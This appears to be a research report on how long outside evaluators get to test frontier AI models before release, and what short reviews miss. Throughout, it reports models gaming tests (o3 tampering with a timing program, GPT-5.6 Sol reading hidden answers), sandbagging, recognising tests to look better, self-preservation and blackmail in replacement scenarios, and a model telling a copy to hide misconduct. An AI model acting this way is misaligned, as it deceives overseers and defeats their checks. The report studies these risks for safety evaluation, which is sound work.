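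Evaluators leave gaps as well. METR lists eleven evaluations it has done in partnership with developers since GPT-4, and the table gives a period for six of them. In November 2025, METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Seven months later, it listed the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no dates, so readers can no longer extend the best series in the record. Chen's one entry for Google has no number, and the compilation covers only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

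This could bias the medians in either direction. Evaluators who had too little time have a reason to say so, because it explains the limits of their results. METR's phrase "only three weeks" seems to be an example. Anthropic itself described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". But developers have a reason to publicise an unusually long period, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. If both happen, very short and very long reviews are over-represented, and the true median could be above or below a week.

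### What evaluators could do in the time

Outside testers rarely get a full week of work from a week of access. AISI's 8 days with Opus 4.5 and SecureBio's 8 days with GPT-5.5 both ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday and so included only six weekdays. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday and a second on the following Monday, ten days before the launch, and has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest.

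Evaluators also divide their time between models. METR had o1-mini for 12 days, but for the last six it also had o1-preview to test. In the spring of 2025, it had 15 days to test both o3 and o4-mini.

Even so, a prepared evaluator can get useful results in a short period. In those 15 days, METR estimated time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. It also found that o3 sometimes cheated. In 5 of 24 attempts at a task to make code run faster, o3 tampered with the program that measured the speed. In its 8 days with GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested two checkpoints on question sets and longer practical tasks, although it found the results of the practical tasks less conclusive.

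The developer then needs time to act on what the evaluators report. METR's tests of o1-preview ended three days before launch. METR sent OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max four days before the system card appeared. AISI finished testing Opus 4.5 about four days before Anthropic released it. A few days may be enough to adjust a filter or postpone a launch, but they leave little time to retrain the model and have the evaluator test it again.

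SecureBio is the exception, because its access to GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI may have needed those weeks to respond to the findings, or the checkpoints may have been out of date by then. Still, the launch date alone does not explain why SecureBio had only 8 days.

### Which version the evaluators tested

Evaluators spent much of the time listed in the table on versions of the model that the public never used. METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, although OpenAI reports that outside assessors of o3 and o4-mini also received the final launch candidates. AISI had an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-4o red teamers spent their ten weeks on a series of snapshots at different stages of training and with different safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, METR had the final checkpoint.

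A longer access window usually has to start earlier, when the model is further from its final form. More time with an early checkpoint gives the developer a better chance to fix what the testers find, but the results are weaker evidence about the released model, as ARC's experience with GPT-4 showed. To both help the developer fix problems and assess the released model, the evaluator has to keep access until the model is final and repeat the important tests on that version.

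OpenAI also notes in its summary of METR's findings on o3 that testing a model's capabilities only after training supports limited assurances about safety, and that testing during development may be important. For example, an evaluator checking whether a model is hiding its abilities could learn things from watching those abilities develop that two more weeks with the finished model would not show.

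### Reviews that build on earlier ones

Evaluators can build on their previous reviews, so the length of a single review doesn't show all the work behind it. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and, a few months later, two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the GPT-5 review, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose the risks it studies. It defined "incremental" as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what it could do with its tools. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR mainly had to check that the model was still within those limits.

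METR found that the model's time horizon was about 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, in line with the trend. It then projected the trend forward, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI already had better models in private use, and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. That was below METR's conservative upper bound of 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the kinds of catastrophic risk it studied. A two-week review could therefore support a conclusion about the next six months, provided that no sudden advance broke the trend.

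OpenAI similarly says that it has worked with its red teams over many launches, so they already know its models and its rules for forbidden content. GPT-4's testers in 2022 lacked this experience, which is a reason not to treat a day of testing then as equal to a day now.

Launches have also become so frequent that long reviews would overlap. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, opened the GPT-5.6 preview nine weeks later and released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks after that. A six-month review of GPT-5.5, starting when SecureBio got access, would have ended in October, about a month after Astra came out. Testing per model appears to have fallen partly because the same effort is spread over more models.

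Earlier work helps less when the new model is very different from the last. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. OpenAI also found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, which makes that reasoning harder for evaluators to rely on. Apollo Research, which looks for this kind of concealment, had only three days with Astra.

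## What testers left undone when time was short

Some evaluators have explained which tests they had to skip, usually in a sentence or two beside their results. A review's length doesn't show this. These evaluators want more access, so they are not neutral, but several name the specific work they could not do. In some of those cases, more time alone would not have been enough.

### METR on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

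In April 2025, METR published reports on its evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of o3 and o4-mini, and called both evaluations preliminary. It did most of the work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a week and said it had three weeks for o3 and o4-mini.

METR had run into the limits of a short review the year before, when it tested OpenAI's o1 models. A small amount of work on the scaffold raised the models' scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Scores that are still rising when a review ends show only the minimum a model can do, so METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities.

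It was unclear whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have been given more tokens. In a forum discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* (2025), a reader pointed out that METR had allowed Claude 2 million tokens per attempt and o3 16 million. A METR employee replied that 2 million had originally been more than models could use. The employee mostly didn't expect a higher limit to help, but conceded that the choice might be out of date and said a colleague was re-examining it. Claude's estimated time horizon of 54 minutes depends on 2 million tokens being enough. Rerunning the tasks with a higher limit is simple, and a longer review would have had time for it.

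The o3 review had a different main gap, which was that METR could not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides its abilities. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of all attempts, which raised the possibility that it might also sandbag. METR noticed no sign of this in o3's outputs but said it would not necessarily show up there. According to OpenAI's summary of the report in its system card, reliable detection would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning. Apollo Research's tests of o3 for deception led to a similar suggestion. Three more weeks of reading the same outputs would have done little to rule out sandbagging. METR still concluded that o3 did not pose significant catastrophic risks.

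### Short notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025, AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic printed in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

AISI put Sonnet 4.5 in situations where it found out that another model would replace it. Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. AISI had taken only "initial steps" to check this result by varying key features of the scenarios, and was still working to make them more realistic and rigorous. It warned that the absolute rates did not indicate how the model would behave in normal use and that only the comparison between models was meaningful.

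Even the comparison is uncertain, because Sonnet 4.5 suspected it was being tested much more often than the earlier models did. It said so without prompting 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, some of the improvement may come from that suspicion.

Apollo Research found strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5 in 0% of cases, against up to 12% for the comparison models. But Sonnet 4.5 unambiguously mentioned being tested in 58% of cases, against 22% for Opus 4.1, and at least sometimes behaved more honestly when it did. Apollo Research could not rule out that this explained part of the low deception rate. To find out, it would have had to compare the model's behaviour with and without the suspicion that it was being tested.

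### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Four months later, this problem kept Apollo Research from reaching a formal conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo Research needed new experiments to interpret its behaviour. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Chen, Apollo Research expected these to take "a significant amount of time" and so gave no formal assessment "at this stage".

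It is unclear how much longer Apollo Research would have needed. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive, said that it was getting harder to tell a genuinely aligned model from one responding to the test, and that his team was developing measures less vulnerable to this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), along with a reply from Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who thought models were probably recognising language and components that many tests share. If Krier is right, evaluators can do some of the work between reviews by writing less recognisable scenarios, but they would still need time with each new model to check whether it recognised them as tests.

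The refusal left little outside evidence about how Opus 4.6 behaves when it has a reason to deceive. In a sabotage risk report that METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic later argued that the model had no dangerous hidden goals, and cited external testing as part of its evidence. But Apollo Research had given no formal assessment, and AISI had tested the model for only three working days. Mowshowitz thinks that allows only limited automated tests, and worries that Anthropic will welcome outside testing only if it is that short. The three days did allow a comparison between models, and he reports that AISI found Opus 4.6 much less likely than Opus 4.5 to sabotage safety research.

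Anthropic was able to run the missing kind of experiment because it could change the model's internal activations. Its researchers recorded the activations produced by pairs of prompts, such as one describing a simulated test and one describing an ordinary conversation, and used the differences to find patterns associated with being tested. Anthropic found that suppressing one of these patterns moderately increased bad conduct in its automated audits, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. In staged tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of bad conduct stayed near zero.

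This result is only partly reassuring. In the blackmail test, Anthropic used another tool to read the model's activations and found that the model often still recognised the test when it no longer mentioned it. Anthropic also suggests that the model may recognise real misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case suppressing the suspicion would make the model look worse than it is. Apollo Research would have needed time and white-box access to repeat the experiment, and even then might not have settled the question.

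### How METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol failed

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how METR scored cheating. On METR's usual scaffold, Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in hidden tests.

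| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Each way of treating the cheating attempts rests on a different assumption about how Sol would have done if it could not cheat. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, assumes Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly. Counting it as success assumes Sol would have solved them all. Discarding the attempts assumes the remaining tasks are representative, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

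The effect of losing those tasks follows from METR's logistic curve, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, uses the logarithm of the time each task takes a human. One can write the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose that *b* is 1 and the longest usable task takes eight hours. A model with a horizon of 71 hours would succeed on it 90% of the time, and one with a horizon of 1,000 hours would succeed 99% of the time. A few attempts cannot distinguish the two. The upper end of METR's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work for one person.

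More time with Sol would probably have brought the three estimates closer together. METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. With a few more weeks, METR could have fixed the faults that Sol exploited, reworded the instructions and repeated the long tasks.

Longer access to GPT-5.6 Sol would not have given METR enough long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in an earlier evaluation, and METR considers its measurements unreliable in that range. The shortage was foreseeable. In the forum discussion of METR's o3 evaluation in April 2025, one participant calculated that if time horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months, METR's main task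 set could no longer be used to measure them in about 12 months. Preparing new long tasks is slow, because each human attempt at a 40-hour task takes a full working week. METR would have had to do this work in the year before the review, and it did not need access to Sol to do it.

A third obstacle was access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if OpenAI detects less misbehaviour in later models, those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that the absence of such evasion is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because checking for it requires deep access to internal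 systems.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It had no time horizon it trusted, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on information from the developer than an independent measurement would.

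### Faults found after release

A fault that becomes known only after a model's release does not necessarily mean that the review was too short. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a fictional company where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The models were "surprisingly likely" to do it. Because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google, it could test their models only after they were released.

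A longer review might have revealed this tendency earlier, but only if someone had thought of a similar scenario. With the scenario already written, a tester could have found the tendency in an afternoon. Without knowing which tests the original reviewers ran, how often and on which version of the model, critics can't tell whether the reviewers ran out of time, overlooked the possibility or had a version that behaved differently.

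The developer may also have known about the fault and released the model anyway. METR caught o3 cheating during its short review in April 2025, and OpenAI described the cheating in the system card on release. Users who saw o3 cheat were therefore seeing something reviewers had already found. That June, METR reported increasingly clear examples of cheating in recent models, and a year later Sol cheated more than any of them.

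Some faults are too rare for any review of realistic length to find. Anthropic notes that a model gets far fewer queries in testing than in use, so a model that misbehaved very rarely could pass unnoticed. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts on Sonnet 4.5 to test for blackmail and similar conduct, and saw two deceptive actions. Suppose a model did something harmful at random in one of every million queries, on average. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*, which is about 5% for 52,000 queries. A tester would need about three million queries to have a 95% chance. Doubling the review's length would raise the chance from 5% to only 10%. A billion queries from the public would produce about a thousand cases.

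### The case for short reviews

Charnock and colleagues point out that long reviews occupy the developer's staff and can disrupt release schedules. Defenders of short reviews can also argue that the days before a release are only a small part of the testing. They can point to the small differences between successive models, access to earlier checkpoints, automated tests, staged release and monitoring of the model in use.

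A short review can be reasonable when a new model differs little from the last. Charnock and colleagues suggest their lightest level of access for minor updates, and METR relied on the earlier GPT-5 review when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But it is hard to know in advance that a change is small. o3 surpassed METR's projections from earlier trends. Opus 4.6 was nominally a minor update to Opus 4.5, yet Anthropic found that most of its automated tests of AI research ability could no longer rule out the next level of risk.

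Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five initially gave answers suggesting that it could or already did, according to results quoted by Mowshowitz. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Mowshowitz objects that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not, while a safety case has to rule it out.

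Tests of Opus 4.6 also showed how much a tester can miss by using a standard set-up. On a task to speed up code for graphics chips, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new scaffold, more than twice its result with Anthropic's usual one. Only the new scaffold's result passed Anthropic's threshold of 300-fold, which the company equates with 40 hours of expert work.

Slow tests can begin sooner if testers get an earlier checkpoint of the model. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and uplift trials for biological weapons on an earlier version of Opus 4.6 because they took longer. It then concluded from automated tests that the two versions had similar dangerous abilities. But Anthropic also reports that its automated tests for the most serious biological risks were "largely saturated", meaning that the model scored too high for them to be informative, so two versions with similar scores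 could still differ on harder work. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found no significant differences between the versions it gave outsiders and the released one. This supports the use of earlier checkpoints, though outsiders received theirs only a week before the release.

Automated tools can collect far more data in a short review than human testers could. AISI could study Sonnet 4.5 quickly partly because Anthropic had shared an early version of an automated testing tool. But in Anthropic's own tests with an automated auditor, Sonnet 4.5 refused or remarked that something looked like a test in about 13% of transcripts, a problem that running more of the same scenarios would not fix.

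Automated checks can also miss deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests, and researchers read the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. They also checked about 200 tasks and found eight on which later checkpoints did worse than earlier ones. Two of the eight had no clear explanation, although Anthropic thought the cause was harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging could "easily go undetected" if the model never put its intention into words.

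A staged release can give evaluators extra time while limiting who can use the model. It helps most if the developer is willing to delay the general release when a test is unresolved. METR published its report on Sol on the first day of the limited preview, with three estimates it did not trust. The 13 days until the general release might have been enough to repair some of the faulty tasks, but not to build a new set of long tasks.

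Monitoring is the strongest part of the defence, because it can catch rare behaviour that no review would. While staff at Anthropic used early versions of Sonnet 4.5 for programming, another model checked about 10% of its actions. The monitor found that Sonnet 4.5 occasionally did something risky, such as writing code with weaker security settings than intended, but did not try to hide it. That finding covers only the cases the monitor caught. Monitoring also works best on harm that a developer can stop or reverse. If someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, they may already have the information by the time monitoring detects it. Outsiders have to examine a developer's monitoring itself to find out whether it would catch a model that was trying to avoid it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains how to analyse whether a developer's internal agents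 could get away with serious harm, and proposes that developers work with METR to produce such evidence and share it with the public.

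## Experiments on how results change with more time and compute

Testers who ran out of time can say which work they skipped, but not what it would have shown. Researchers can partly find out by testing the same model with different amounts of effort. They often vary the token budget, which is the number of tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task before the evaluator stops it. A model that runs out of tokens close to a solution gets the same score as one that made no progress.

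### Larger token budgets

In June 2026, AISI researchers published a large study of this kind, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of those attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement.

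Every model used the same simple scaffold. When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended early if three in a row were equivalent. The table shows how much the average score rose when the researchers extended the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
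|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

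A larger increase in budget does not reliably bring a larger gain in scores. HealthBench scores barely changed when the budget grew 625-fold, while a tenfold increase raised FrontierMath scores by almost 12 points. The FrontierMath figure is weak evidence, though, because the researchers used only twelve of its problems, so the gain amounts to one or two more problems solved.

Scores on the software benchmarks rose little with larger token budgets, partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would therefore have underestimated performance considerably, but stopping at 7 million would have made very little difference.

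McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as flat if, at the end of the tested range, the score was rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models' curves had flattened on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six were still rising at 10 million. Increasing tokens by only about a third raised scores there by an average of 1.3 points. If scores kept rising at that rate, which they may not, a budget of 100 million tokens would add another 9 points.

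The study also drew on AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. None of the ten models' scores had levelled off by that limit. About 8% of AISI's tasks of this kind were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and AISI found that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million. A reviewer with a limit of 1 million tokens would have recorded false negatives on all of that 8%.

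Five of the models also attempted a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, using up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at that limit. The other two had leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model can do no better or that the test has become too easy for it.

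Newer models generally gain more from a large budget. When AISI and Irregular gave older and newer models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns, both groups improved substantially, but the newer models used the extra tokens more productively. McFadyen and colleagues analysed six benchmarks to find the reasons for such gains. Newer models solved tasks that older ones could not on all six and solved tasks more consistently on five, but needed fewer tokens per solution on only four. A budget that was more than enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, even if the newer model is more efficient.

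Extra spending doesn't reliably improve results on some tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares two security benchmarks by rescoring finished runs as if the evaluator had stopped them at a lower cost. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, success rose with spending. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a comparatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not reliably do better. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit.

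### Repeated attempts

In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, letting a model answer more than once raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. Scores on FrontierMath and HealthBench reached 90% of their gain within three answers, while those on Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13.

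These gains come partly from the scoring, which gave a model full credit if any of its answers was right. A user without an answer key would not know which answer to trust. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Giving credit for any right answer makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but it makes less sense for a novice who has no quick way to check advice on a laboratory procedure.

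An evaluator can also divide a fixed number of tokens among several separate attempts. With ten short attempts instead of one long one, the chance of at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by less than three points, and ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget was near its maximum. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

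Money can only partly replace calendar time, because extra compute lets an evaluator run separate attempts in parallel but doesn't shorten each attempt. If the newest models show their full ability only in long attempts, the evaluator has to wait for those to finish.

### From a curve to the length of a review

These curves don't show how long a whole review should take. Taken alone, the HealthBench result would suggest that testers could stop after a few thousand tokens, while the hacking results would suggest that 50 million is too few, even though both come from the same research programme and include several of the same models. A review covers many abilities, each with its own curve, and includes work that a token budget doesn't measure, such as finding experts and reading transcripts.

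The curves also depend on the set-up. McFadyen and colleagues used one general scaffold and call their results a conservative lower bound on what extra compute can achieve. HealthBench scores might rise with a different scaffold or grader. In METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, changing the scaffold appeared to more than double the estimated time horizon, a larger effect than most of the budget increases in AISI's study. Building and tuning new scaffolds is some of the slowest work in a review, and budget experiments leave it out.

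Evaluators sometimes choose a low token limit. AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks, although it knows that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, which is useful for following a trend, but the results are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

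A light test will miss an ability that appears only above 10 million tokens, which is a weakness of the common advice to begin with light tests. INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation, recommends that evaluators with few resources start this way and go deeper if they find a signal, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators can reduce the risk of missing such abilities by giving a large budget to at least a sample of the hardest tasks. They can also publish the whole curve of scores against budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see whether scores were still rising when testing stopped.

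### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Some failures don't depend on how long a model works. A model may, for example, do something harmful in only one run out of a thousand. To catch such a failure, the evaluator needs many runs, and can calculate how many with the same formula that gives the odds for Anthropic's 52,000 prompts on Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose the behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each run. The chance that one run does not show it is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of *n* runs shows it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

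1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)^*n* must equal 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*.

| True rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 10% |

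By the same calculation, if *n* independent runs show no cases, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 runs with no cases, the upper bound is one in 1,000, which still allows up to about a thousand cases in a million uses.

With few runs, the approximation is inaccurate and the exact formula gives a very weak bound. A model that fails a task in all five attempts could still have a success rate of up to 45%. ARC Evals ran each of its agents only once per task in 2023, and a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. For a dangerous task, even a 20% success rate could be serious, because an attacker can try again.

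Seeing a behaviour once is also much easier than measuring how common it is. Three cases in 3,000 runs suggest a rate of 1 per 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. A reviewer needs far more runs to show that a behaviour occurs twice as often in a new model as in the last one than to show that it occurs at all.

All of this assumes that runs are independent, but test runs often aren't. An evaluator may get 3,000 runs by repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the model's misbehavior depends only on the scenario, the repetitions add no information and the evaluator has just 30 observations. Finding no misbehavior then gives an upper bound of about 10% on the misbehavior rate, instead of 0.1%.

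Most cases lie in between. A standard statistical correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 100 runs per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 runs give about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1.1%. The solution is to write a larger and more varied set of scenarios, which mostly takes human effort.

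Evaluators need more runs if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 58% of cases in Apollo Research's evaluation. Suppose a model recognises that share of tests, behaves perfectly in all of them and otherwise misbehaves once in 1,000 runs. Its rate of misbehaviour in testing falls to 0.42 per 1,000 runs, so the evaluator needs about 7,100 runs instead of 3,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the misbehaviour, and the 3/*n* bound applies only to how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

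The real effect may be worse than this example suggests, because the scenarios most likely to provoke serious misconduct may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. With enough compute, a red team can easily complete three thousand short runs in a week, but it may need much longer to make the scenarios convincing enough for the results to be valid.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Some questions require human participants as well as model runs, such as how much AI would help an untrained person with the laboratory skills that making a biological weapon could require. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They call their uplift study the largest and longest trial of its kind.

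The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The control group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants in both groups worked alone on five tasks, which ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. Together, the tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

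The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

On other measures, the AI group did somewhat better. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis planned only after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

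Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small. They had expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a similar calculation, an evaluator would need roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, although the pooled analysis makes a very large effect unlikely.

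This kind of test cannot fit into a one-week access window. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours per person, and participants attended 37 on average. In total, participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, more than ten times the highest estimate for all of GPT-4's outside experts. More participants would have made the result more precise but no quicker to obtain, because several of the procedures take days. Even the six-day advantage in cell culture is almost as long as a typical access window. Before the first session, the researchers also had to recruit participants, get approval from an ethics board and train everyone in laboratory safety.

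The models changed during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A developer could hardly hold back each new model for a trial like this. Such a trial is mainly useful for showing how far evaluators can trust quicker tests.

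Those quicker tests gave much more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on biology problems at a computer, those with AI beat those without it on seven of eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. Models working alone often did better than novices using them.

The two studies used different people and tasks, so they don't measure the gap precisely. But a review that relied only on computer-based tests could overestimate how much a model helps in a laboratory. The trial could also underestimate how much the same models would help more skilled users. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against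 treating their result as the worst case.

Studies with people can be much shorter when the work happens entirely on a computer. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training program and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. A prepared evaluator with participants on call could run a study like this within a week of getting access, but it would not measure skills that people have to practise by hand.

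### Longer tasks

As models improve, evaluators need harder tasks to find their limits, and harder tasks usually take longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models' time horizons, as measured by METR, were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

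Longer tasks take many more tokens. AISI compared the time a person needs with the tokens a model uses on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. These are only orders of magnitude, but they imply that a task 60 times as long takes about 1,000 times as many tokens, so each doubling of task length roughly triples the number of tokens.

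By this rule, a 27-hour task would take hundreds of millions of tokens, more than the largest budget in AISI's study. At 500 million tokens per attempt, five attempts at each of 30 such tasks would use 75 billion. Testing for rare behaviour can take thousands of runs, and 3,000 runs of a task that takes 10 million tokens would use 30 billion. An evaluator may therefore have enough tokens for either long tasks or thousands of runs, but not both.

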